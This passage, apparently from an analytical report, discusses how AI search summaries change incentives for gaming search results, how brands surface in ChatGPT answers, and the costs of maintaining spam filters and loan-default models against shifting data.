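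AI answers also change who gains from gaming search results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches. Only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources, while 15% of users who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. A review site that earns money from clicks would therefore gain much less from being cited in a summary than from ranking high in ordinary results.

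A brand can gain from a mention even if nobody clicks a link. In Chen and Koudas's data, in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the cited pages named that brand. The model's existing associations with brands also affected its recommendations. Revealing the brand names of products described from fixed profiles reduced the share of answers that put Spectrum in the top three by 33 percentage points.

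Companies therefore have a reason to influence what models learn in training. Chen and Koudas suggest that this could work, but they haven't tested it. Such gaming would also be slow, because a company that planted favourable text today would see the effect only in a later model. The developer might not notice the problem until then either.

### The cost of keeping up

A spam filter that blocks more spam may also block more wanted mail. In Dalvi and colleagues' test with undisguised spam, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two wanted ones. When the researchers multiplied the penalty for blocking a wanted message by 100, the filter blocked only one wanted message but missed 165 spam messages.

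Defences also need people. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to automate much of the work of updating filters, but expected that people would always have to step in because opponents are resourceful and unpredictable. Google's eleven ranking updates in about a year suggest that search needs people too, though the count doesn't show how many worked on them.

Updating less often can save some of this cost. Rahman and Tabassum compared ways of maintaining a loan-default model over nine years, assuming that retraining costs five units and adjusting the predicted probabilities costs one. Retraining every year cost 45 units and raised the average AUC from 0.608 to 0.661. Updating the model only when the data had shifted substantially cost 12 units and raised it to 0.641, about 60% of the improvement for about a quarter of the cost. But the researchers used data from all nine years to choose when to update,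 so a lender that had to decide as it went along might do worse.

Much of the cost of defending a model stays the same however many people use it. A $10 million-a-year team costs $1 per user for a service with 10 million users, and one cent per user for a service with a billion. A popular email service can therefore afford to find and block new tricks faster, which reduces the delay that extra reports alone can't remove. A lender has less control over its delay because it has to wait to see whether borrowers repay, however much it spends.
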